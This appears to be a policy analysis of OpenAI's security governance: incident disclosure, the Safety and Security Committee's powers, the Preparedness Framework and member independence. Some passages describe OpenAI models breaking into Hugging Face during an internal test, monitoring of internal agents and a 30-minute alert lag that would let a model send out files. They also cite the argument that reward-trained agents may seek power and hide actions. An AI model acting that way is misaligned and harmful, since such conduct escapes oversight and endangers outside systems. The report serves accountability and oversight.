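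OpenAI introduced a limited version of such a route in September 2026, for cases in which its models misbehave. Any employee may flag an incident for review, and OpenAI aims to disclose the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Fried and Sabin reported that employees who are overruled on disclosure can take the matter to senior leadership. That helps if a middle manager wants to keep an incident quiet, but would not help if senior leaders did.

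AI models now have some of the access that insiders have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described four forms of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring. It also covered models that OpenAI's staff use at work. Employees can connect these models to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so OpenAI relies more on real-time monitoring to stop the models from leaking data or getting around restrictions.

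According to the newsletter AiNews, an earlier monitor for internal coding agents rated each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerted a security incident team if something looked wrong. This helps with investigating a leak, but a model that sent out a file early in a long session would have had plenty of time to send more before the alert.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its security staff and infrastructure

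After the review, in October 2024, OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer, the job he had previously held at the software company Palantir. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the chief information security officer among the officers who may propose changes to it. This shows who is responsible for security, but not how many people work for him.

The framework also mentions SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. This is more demanding than checking their design on a single day. OpenAI has ISO 27001 certification, which covers how a company manages its security risks, and says its program follows related standards for cloud services and privacy. These checks make it less likely that OpenAI lacks basic procedures, but a company can pass them without a fixed number of analysts on duty.

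Like "additional staffing", "continued investment" in infrastructure is vague, because OpenAI named no sum or starting point. Most of the visible work came after the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly. SecurityWeek reported that jobs running untrusted code now had to use stronger sandboxes (isolated environments). ITHome reported that by November, the environments for training frontier models had no connection to the live internet.

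This is a real investment, but it is hard to attribute to a recommendation made nearly two years earlier, and it mainly concerns research. Raj noted that Control Room covers only research infrastructure. OpenAI's systems for serving customers are more centralized, and the company could already take models down on them.

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack its defenses. Cathedral's chief executive praised OpenAI in the announcement, but he is not an independent judge because his firm is a partner in the project. The results will be more informative, especially if OpenAI says which systems the attackers reached.

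METR may provide a more independent assessment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to let METR assess its monitoring and the alignment of its models, concentrating on its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). The outside assessors can see source code and monitoring systems and talk to the responsible engineers, depending on what they need. This could test the claims about detection much better than a certificate does, though the work concerns models and not human intruders.

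OpenAI now supports requirements that go beyond voluntary promises. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. The paper lists weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among the problems that have persisted in cybersecurity for decades. Such rules could give outsiders a minimum standard to check developers against, which the 2024 recommendations do not provide.

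### The proposed sharing center

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is an organization through which companies, usually in one industry, warn each other about attacks. If an AI developer finds that someone is sending its engineers fake job offers containing malicious software, it can give the center the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The center passes these on without naming the victim, and other members can search their logs for the same signs and write rules to detect them.

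The first company to report gets little immediate benefit and risks embarrassment, lawsuits or regulatory attention. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes this problem in a separate government forum, a new council that the Department of Homeland Security set up without the liability protections of its predecessor. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health industry's information-sharing center, said the government had to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

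The 2023 forum theft shows how such a center might help AI companies. OpenAI did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was acting alone. Other developers might have seen the same hacker and been able to confirm or correct that belief, but only if OpenAI had been willing to tell them about the theft.

In September 2024, OpenAI was considering a threat-sharing center for "entities within the AI sector". The US government's AI Action Plan proposed a broader one in July 2025. It called on the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. AI developers might join, but the plan was as much about protecting companies that use AI as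 those that build it.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's threat-sharing center, welcomed the attention to sharing but argued for using existing centers rather than creating a new one. This makes sense for ordinary attacks, since a thief who steals passwords from a bank can use much the same methods against an AI company. The case for a specialized center is stronger for threats such as the theft of model weights, which most banks and hospitals have never faced.

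In February 2026 the government's AI information-sharing center was still under discussion. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive noted that the plan also gave the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House cyber director a role in creating the information-sharing center. Andersen said the government wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry.

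In July 2026 the White House launched a different body, Gold Eagle. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, described it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI companies and infrastructure operators use it to coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities and avoid duplicating work. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported that it would cover weaknesses found by advanced AI systems. Gold Eagle shares information between AI companies and others to fix software flaws, while the center OpenAI was evaluating would warn AI companies about attacks on them.

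It was also unclear which agency would lead the government's work on AI security. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that called for CISA to lead the protection of models and data centers. But the new AI task force that the White House promoted that autumn did not include CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

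No dedicated AI-ISAC appears to have opened by November 2026. Developers can still exchange information privately, and OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on feedback from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI promised only to evaluate a center, not to create one, and it has not published the result of that evaluation.

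## What the committee has authority to decide

The committee cannot direct OpenAI's security staff as a chief executive could, and the staff report to the company's managers. The committee's authority comes from a few documents that OpenAI and two state attorneys general wrote in 2024 and 2025. The board resolution that defines the committee's powers and the contract that lets it refuse some of the company's plans are among the most important, and both were still unpublished in September 2026.

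### From advice to a power of delay

In May 2024 the committee could only advise the full board, which was free to ignore its recommendations. These could concern any of OpenAI's "projects and operations", a phrase broad enough to cover anything from a model launch to office security.

The board went further on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's new membership. It acted by unanimous written consent, which means that all the directors signed a resolution instead of meeting to vote on it. Altman was a director, so he must have signed. The part of the resolution quoted in the California memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025) gives the committee the job of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". The memorandum introduces the quotation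 with "including", so the resolution presumably grants other powers too.

Because its remit covers "practices," the committee can ask whether OpenAI has a rule on access to model weights and whether staff follow it. But overseeing and reviewing practices does not give it authority to decide them, and its scope is narrower than it was in May. Model weights and training code clearly belong to model development, while payroll records probably do not. The committee could reasonably claim the online forum that a hacker entered in 2023, because employees discussed the company's technology there, though that case is less clear.

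The public announcement included a stronger power to delay releases, but its scope was ambiguous because OpenAI described it as part of overseeing launches "along with the full board". The committee may have been able to delay a release by itself, or it may have needed the full board to agree. If it needed the board's agreement, the power to delay would have added little to its power to give advice, since Altman and the other directors could refuse.

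In an update on its voluntary commitments the following February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", and did not mention the full board. That supports the first reading, although a company's summary for a summit is weaker evidence than the resolution itself would be. Neither description mentions a power over security between releases.

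### The California memorandum and Delaware's terms

After the 2025 restructuring, the committee belonged to one corporation and the models to another. A committee of the nonprofit's board has no automatic power over a separate company, so the committee needed a contract.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over the restructuring because both supervise charities and could have objected to it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed to a memorandum with the nonprofit. Under paragraph 9, the committee stays with the nonprofit and keeps the powers in the 2024 resolution. The company and the nonprofit also promised to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over certain company actions.

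An approval right means that the company needs the committee's agreement before it goes ahead. This one covers "PBC actions", meaning things the company does, and it is unclear whether inaction counts. The actions must relate to safety and security "as described above". That phrase refers to the 2024 resolution, so the right is probably limited, as the resolution is, to model development and deployment. The word "effective" suggests that the committee must be able to block an action in practice, even if no one formally asks for its approval.

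The phrase most likely to cause disputes is "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". It ties the new right to what the committee was already doing before the restructuring, which the memorandum calls the Recapitalization. In public, OpenAI had mostly described the committee reviewing releases, so the company could argue that the committee's approval right covers little else. The committee may have been doing more than OpenAI disclosed, which would make the right broader, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

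The contract might settle the matter. Bonta's office is entitled to a prompt copy and to any material amendments. But according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates critical of the restructuring, OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract by September 2026, including whether it was still in place. The campaign also repeated its request from the year before that OpenAI publish the 2024 resolution.

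Under paragraph 11, which is clearer, the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Suppose OpenAI's tests show that a new model falls below the level at which its rules require extra protection against cyberattacks. The committee could still hold the model back, or allow its release only if OpenAI restricted who could use it. The paragraph does not mention the full board, which was part of the September 2024 description, and the committee can act for security reasons as well as safety reasons.

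The committee's power to stop work on a model that OpenAI is still training is less certain. Power before release matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack. Halting a release is the most drastic measure in paragraph 11, and the company could argue that halting a training run goes further. The committee could answer that moving a test to a safer environment is a milder step than canceling a product, and that the 2024 resolution covers development as well as deployment. The committee's argument seems better, but no court has ruled on the question.

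Paragraph 8 limits the reasons directors may use in decisions about safety and security. In these decisions, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not balance stockholders' returns against the public purpose, as they usually would. The same rule covers the committee's members. For example, when deciding whether to spend $50 million on isolating research systems, they may not count the effect on profits as a reason against it.

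That rules out one bad reason for a decision but doesn't determine what the decision should be. A director could sincerely argue that the money would benefit humanity more if OpenAI spent it on medical research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which could bias the committee toward speed. Because the nonprofit spends its money on charity, a director could present that growth as good for the mission.

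The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", so its scope depends largely on who classifies a decision. If managers treat the choice of a cheaper data-center supplier as a business matter, they may avoid both the committee's approval and the requirement to consider only the mission. The campaign regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

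Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained matching terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) called the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". It listed the duty to consider only the mission and the power to require mitigations, but not the contractual approval right. It seems to omit that right only because it is a summary, since Not For Private Gain matched California's paragraph 9 to paragraph 7 of Delaware's formal statement.

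If Bonta and the nonprofit disagree about the memorandum, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. The memorandum remains in force until both agree in writing to end it. An employee who believed the company was ignoring the committee probably could not sue under the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the attorney general and the nonprofit. The nonprofit must also tell Bonta before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not let him veto it. The memorandum requires at least 21 days' notice of a change to the company's mission but sets no minimum for a change to the committee's authority.

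### The committee's role in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI sets the risk thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the second version of which dates from April 2025. It covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and some powerful systems that only its staff use. The process runs in this order:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
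2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more tests.
3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
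5. The committee oversees leadership's decisions.

People who work for the chief executive therefore rate the risk, and leadership makes the final decision before the committee reviews it. "Oversight" could mean anything from reading a summary to overturning that decision. The memorandum gives the committee clearer authority, because the committee can demand more protection even if the advisory group and leadership both found the existing safeguards sufficient.

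The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a High model before deployment, but it requires security controls during development. Requiring security earlier makes sense because a thief can take the weights before launch.

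All three categories of High capability require security controls "meeting High standard". For self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, these controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists at the High level. The standard is in an appendix of illustrative examples, which OpenAI warns against treating as a definitive checklist. A committee member can therefore ask whether the controls are good enough for a High model, but managers have plenty of room to argue that they are.

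OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to announce this, find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Even if OpenAI met those conditions, the committee could use paragraph 11 to insist on the original safeguards.

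#### What changed in 2026

When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The campaign Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally and omits the rule on stopping development at the Critical level. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The campaign argued that for OpenAI this means the Frontier Governance Framework, so the penalty applies more clearly to the weaker document.

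According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The 2025 rule for that level required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was tightening security for its more capable models, including the encryption of their weights, and had paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

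On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

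Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying the controls. OpenAI said in August that some Astra training and evaluations already met its strictest security requirements, while many other workloads remained paused. If those requirements were the missing Critical standard, OpenAI could continue the work that met them. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising the standard when it should already have had one in place. The objection is fair, because writing the rules early is meant to stop a company from adjusting them to suit a model it wants to finish.

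It is also unclear who approved the new standard. In September 2024, OpenAI promised that the committee would approve its safety and security framework, but the August 2026 post on the new controls does not mention the committee. Under these controls, when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Part-time directors could not decide that quickly, but they could decide whether 30 minutes is the right limit. In November 2026, OpenAI still described the committee as overseeing determinations about risk, which its staff may review with the Safety Advisory Group.

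### Three test cases

An approval right is a veto, so it works best when someone proposes to do something. The worst security problems often come from neglect. The company might leave an old account open or put off hiring analysts without ever proposing anything the committee could refuse.

The answers below are inferences from the published wording. The unpublished contract could change the second and third.

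| Decision | If the company proposes a change | If the company does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release because the weights are poorly protected | The committee can block the release | The committee can still block the release |
| Require two people to approve access to weights, with no release pending | It can probably refuse a plan to drop the rule | It can probably require the rule, but the company could contest this |
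| Change the security budget or replace the head of security | It might be able to refuse a deep cut or a new appointment | It probably cannot set a budget or dismiss anyone |

#### Delaying a release over poorly protected weights

The committee can halt a model's release under paragraph 11 if, for example, it learns just before launch that 300 accounts can copy the model's weights. This authority matters most when the model does not have High capabilities, because the Preparedness Framework already requires better security for models that do. Kolter has testified that the committee has formally requested delays to models, but it is not public whether security was ever the reason.

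A delay protects the weights mainly by giving the company a strong reason to remove the unnecessary accounts, because it cannot sell the model until it has done so. The delay itself does little to protect the weights, which sit on the company's servers whether or not customers can use the model. A launch may increase the exposure a little, since serving customers usually means copying the weights to more machines. The directors may not treat the lost sales as a reason to let the release go ahead.

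In this case, the committee could use its veto to respond to a failure to act. It might not have been able to stop the company from neglecting its access controls, but it could block the model release the company wanted afterward.

#### Requiring two people to approve access

Suppose that, six months before its next launch, OpenAI wants to exempt a research team from its rule that more than one person must approve access to sensitive weights. The exemption relates to security in model development, so the committee should be able to refuse it. But the committee would first have to know about the plan, and an engineer could easily consider the exemption too minor to report.

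If the team never had such a rule, the committee has no proposal to refuse and would have to require the rule as a mitigation measure. The rule fits the ordinary meaning of that term because it reduces the risk that a single person could steal the model. The company's best reply is that paragraph 11 deals with releases and the thresholds for them, so the committee can impose conditions only when a release is in question.

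The committee probably has the better argument. The words "up to and including" make a halted release the most severe of several possible measures, and the power would mean little if the committee had to wait for a launch to use the milder ones. The committee could also argue that continuing to train a model is itself an action, and approve the next training run only if the company adopts the rule. Because an AI company is always training something, this would give the committee a strong way to address the company's failures to act, but only if the contract treats training runs as actions that need approval.

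If the company agrees to the rule and then delays it, the nonprofit could try to enforce its contract in court, or the committee could threaten to block the next release. That threat would do less good here than just before a launch, because six months is a long time to leave the weights exposed.

#### The security budget and the head of security

Cutting a company's security spending by a third is an action relating to security in the everyday sense, but part of that money protects payroll, offices and customer billing, which have little to do with model development. The approval right must also be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI's September 2024 description of the committee's work did not mention budgets.

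The committee would have a better claim if it demanded a result instead of a sum of money. It could require three analysts to be on duty at all times to watch the systems that hold unreleased weights. By the staffing calculation above, that takes about 16 people, and the company would have to pay them. But the company could meet the requirement by moving analysts from another system, so the committee would need to check what the company had given up.

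The committee would find it harder to use its authority against a failure to act, such as keeping a budget the same while the company doubles in size. It could argue that adopting each year's budget is a new action that needs its approval, but that stretches the wording, and managers would reasonably object that the committee was starting to run the company.

Replacing the head of security is harder still. The committee might be able to refuse a new appointment if the contract counts it as a security action. But keeping a poor security chief requires no decision that the committee could refuse, so it would have to persuade others to act. The nonprofit's board can appoint and remove the company's directors, who can pressure or replace the chief executive. But the power over directors belongs to the whole nonprofit board, which includes Altman and consists mostly of the company's own directors.

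### How critics and the attorneys general read the terms

Few critics claimed that the terms were worthless. In 2025, the Not For Private Gain campaign called the approval rights the most important change from OpenAI's original proposal, which would have left the nonprofit without an oversight role. It said the committee's powers appeared broad but were "either under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents". By September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the campaign wrote that the public did not know what the committee could approve in practice. It argued that OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing the relevant parts of the contract. It also wanted OpenAI to confirm that the contract would remain in force after a stock market listing.

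Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, interpreted the committee's powers more broadly in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. He thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, including a right to control safety procedures as well as halt releases. Under his interpretation, the committee would win the second test case. But he said much would depend on who sat on the committee and how active they were.

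Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. A more precise contract could not answer this criticism, because it helps only if the directors are willing to use it. Still, a director is more likely to challenge the chief executive if she can point to a clause that clearly gives her the right.

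Jennings judged the result against OpenAI's first proposal, which would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing its business. Her office spent more than a year reviewing the company's plans with outside lawyers and financial advisers. She said the final structure "requires primacy for safety and security". That fairly describes the rule on directors' reasons and the power over releases. It is harder to apply to everyday security, where the company can cause harm by neglect and the committee's rights depend on documents the public cannot read.

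The attorneys general may have a remedy if the committee fails to act. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who, given its mission, are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argued that she and Bonta could intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to require adequate mitigations or halt a dangerous release. They would have to prove why the directors had not acted, which would be difficult without a written record, so the campaign wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to document its important decisions as it made them.

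Bonta said he would be "keeping a close eye" on OpenAI. He is better placed to do so than the critics because the contract has to go to his office, and he can see whether it covers training runs or budgets. The memorandum does not require him to make the contract public.

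## Who sits on the committee and how it learns what is happening

The committee's members work part time, and most of what they know about OpenAI comes from people who answer to Altman. Their right to refuse the company's plans is of little use if they hear about those plans too late. How well they oversee security depends on what they already understand, how freely they can disagree with management, and whether they can find out things management hasn't told them.

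### The members since September 2024

Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman made up the committee after the executives left in September 2024. All four were still directors of the nonprofit two years later, and OpenAI has not announced that any of them left the committee. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, joined them in September 2026.

Kolter, the chair, runs a university machine-learning department and can judge whether a model test is sound. Nakasone is the only member who has led a large security organization, so he is most likely to know what to ask about logs, night shifts and administrators' accounts. D'Angelo runs a software company and was on the board that fired Altman in 2023. Seligman is a lawyer, which should help when the committee and the company disagree about what their contract covers.

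Christiano brings the committee more expertise in AI models than in security. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has evaluated advanced models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

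In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that humans could catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He thinks AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers could be several months or several years away. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this danger is more than theoretical.

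He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He does not discuss stolen weights or employees' access to secrets in his statement.

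Christiano also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining the committee, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

A footnote in the nonprofit's announcement says that Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". This almost certainly refers to his work at CAISI, where he holds that title, and not to his work on the committee. Without the recusal, he could be evaluating models from OpenAI or its competitors for the government while helping to govern OpenAI.

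### Three tests of independence

People who call the committee independent may mean that its members are not executives, that they are not directors of the company, or that they have no financial interest in its success. A member can be independent in one of these senses but not another. Executives would be reviewing their own work or their boss's. A director may already have approved the plan under review. Someone with a financial interest may lose money if the committee delays a release.

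| Member | Not an executive | Not a director of the company | No financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Passes | Passes | Uncertain, because of a past advisory role |
| Adam D'Angelo | Passes | Fails | Fails, because his company is a customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Passes | Fails | No commercial tie listed by critics |
| Nicole Seligman | Passes | Fails | No commercial tie listed by critics |
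| Paul Christiano | Passes, though he is a former employee | Passes | Uncertain, because he may or may not hold shares |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo was the only committee member among the six. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.

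D'Angelo's interest matters more for some decisions than others. Poe might lose business if the committee delayed a popular model. But Quora is also a customer that wants its data kept safe, so its interests may well favor tighter security. The conflict is probably sharpest when the committee wants to delay a release to make OpenAI fix its security.

Kolter was not among the six. But when he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI's announcement listed him as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. Gray Swan could gain from stricter rules or from OpenAI's business, and the committee ought to say whether he still has that role. Christiano's statement and the nonprofit's announcement do not mention whether he kept any shares from his four years at OpenAI.

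OpenAI's official definition of independence is less demanding. The restructuring terms require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide whether an outside relationship disqualifies someone. If only management roles disqualify a director, the company easily meets this requirement, because Altman is the only director in management. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and that two directors who joined in July 2026 lead banks that are OpenAI customers.

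### Two boards with mostly the same people

After the 2025 restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, because two boards with different members could give managers conflicting instructions or spend months arguing over which should decide.

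The drawback is that directors have to supervise themselves. For example, if the board approved a plan to rent cheaper data centers, the committee might then have to decide whether the plan exposed unreleased model weights. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman would be reviewing a plan they may have voted for a week earlier. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need at least one of those three to change sides to block the plan.

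The California memorandum has two provisions that limit the overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards. Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit only on the nonprofit's board and gives the chair full rights to observe the company's board meetings. Paragraph 14 requires at least one more director to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. In July 2026 the nonprofit appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the company's board.

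Christiano's appointment on 9 September appears to meet the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. The nonprofit said that he would only be a non-voting observer at the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which would have disqualified him, but the nonprofit is the better source on its own appointment. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone, which suggests a director giving up a company seat. It recruited someone new instead, but paragraph 14, as Not For Private Gain summarizes it, does not specify where the director has to come from.

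The appointment also gives the nonprofit the kind of director that Not For Private Gain had called for, someone with the expertise to oversee the company as well as give away money. But the two boards still largely overlap, as nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers for when the two organizations' interests conflict. The question became more pressing on 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued over the company's testing of its models, naming both the nonprofit and the company as defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the nonprofit's best defense were that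 the company had not told it enough, a lawyer representing both could hardly make that argument.

### How information reaches the committee

OpenAI's directors have had strong powers but poor information before. In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023) reported that the framework left releases to company leaders but gave the board the "right to reverse decisions". To use that right, the directors would need to know what the leaders had decided and have reliable evidence about the risks.

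According to Toner, the directors who fired Altman had lacked both. In an interview on *The TED AI Show* the week OpenAI formed the committee, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Taylor replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and concluded that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted it. His reply did not address whether the board had been well informed.

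That board could dismiss the chief executive, which is a much greater power than any the committee has. If Toner is right, that power did not help the directors learn what was happening, and she had no independent source to check Altman's account against. The committee now has several sources, but management has some control over most of them.

| Source of information | What management controls |
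|---|---|
| Briefings by company leaders | What the leaders include and when they report it |
| Regular technical reports | The employees who write them |
| Contact with safety and security teams | Probably who attends, and always their pay and promotion |
| Observing the company's board meetings | Most of the papers and presentations, but not the observers' right to attend |
| Staff and resources under the services agreement | Possibly which staff it provides, since the agreement is unpublished |
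| Employee complaints | The internal investigation, but not an employee's choice to complain |
| Outside assessors | The scope of their work and much of their access |

The entries about control are inferences from how OpenAI and others describe each arrangement.

Briefings and reports can be accurate and still omit problems. For instance, a head of security might truthfully report that analysts closed 98 percent of alerts within an hour but not mention that the logs from one research system had stopped arriving. The committee would find out only if someone asked whether the logs were complete.

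Contact with the safety and security teams makes it easier for committee members to ask questions. An engineer may explain a problem that her manager's slides mark as green. OpenAI wrote that the committee would have contact with "representatives" of the teams, but that wording leaves open who picks them and whether a manager is present. The contact would be far more useful if committee members could speak privately, and without notice, to team members of their choice.

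Kolter and Christiano are non-voting observers on the company's board. They hear what its directors hear but may have no right to see more than the board's papers. Delaware law lets a company's directors examine its books and records for purposes related to their job. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have that right at the company, but Kolter and Christiano do not, unless the unpublished contract grants it. The nonprofit could ask for records as a shareholder, but that process is slower and narrower.

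An awkward consequence of paragraphs 10 and 14 is that the two members most independent of the company have the weakest legal claim to see its files. They could ask one of the other three to request a document for them. It would be simpler for the contract to give every committee member the right to inspect security records, and perhaps it already does.

**Employee complaints** could reach the committee without going through management. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to let employees who work on severe risks report dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. As written, that covers the three committee members on the company's board but not the two observers, though OpenAI could easily send the reports to them too.

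Employees also have to believe it is safe to speak up. Aschenbrenner said he received a formal warning for sending his memo to directors. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders on safety. The firings may have been justified, but Mowshowitz thought they could still discourage others. Employees who are unsure what they may tell outside safety researchers may also be unsure what they can tell directors.

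### Part-time members and no known staff

Even with full access to information, the committee would need time to use it. Not For Private Gain noted that the committee consists only of part-time directors, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping them oversee the company. Kolter testified in the spring of 2026 that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it had announced were for grantmaking and general operations. By September the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

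The committee would probably not have time to read all the evidence from a single large incident. During the Hugging Face attack and the events before it, OpenAI's models exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. If all five committee members gave one day a week to OpenAI, they would together do the work of one full-time person, and they have many other things to oversee.

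Professional investigators also struggled. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who examined the incident had six days on site and acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" with worse judgment than human researchers. Directors need someone who can tell them whether the investigators had enough time and which conclusions are shaky.

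Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk challenged OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He said the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

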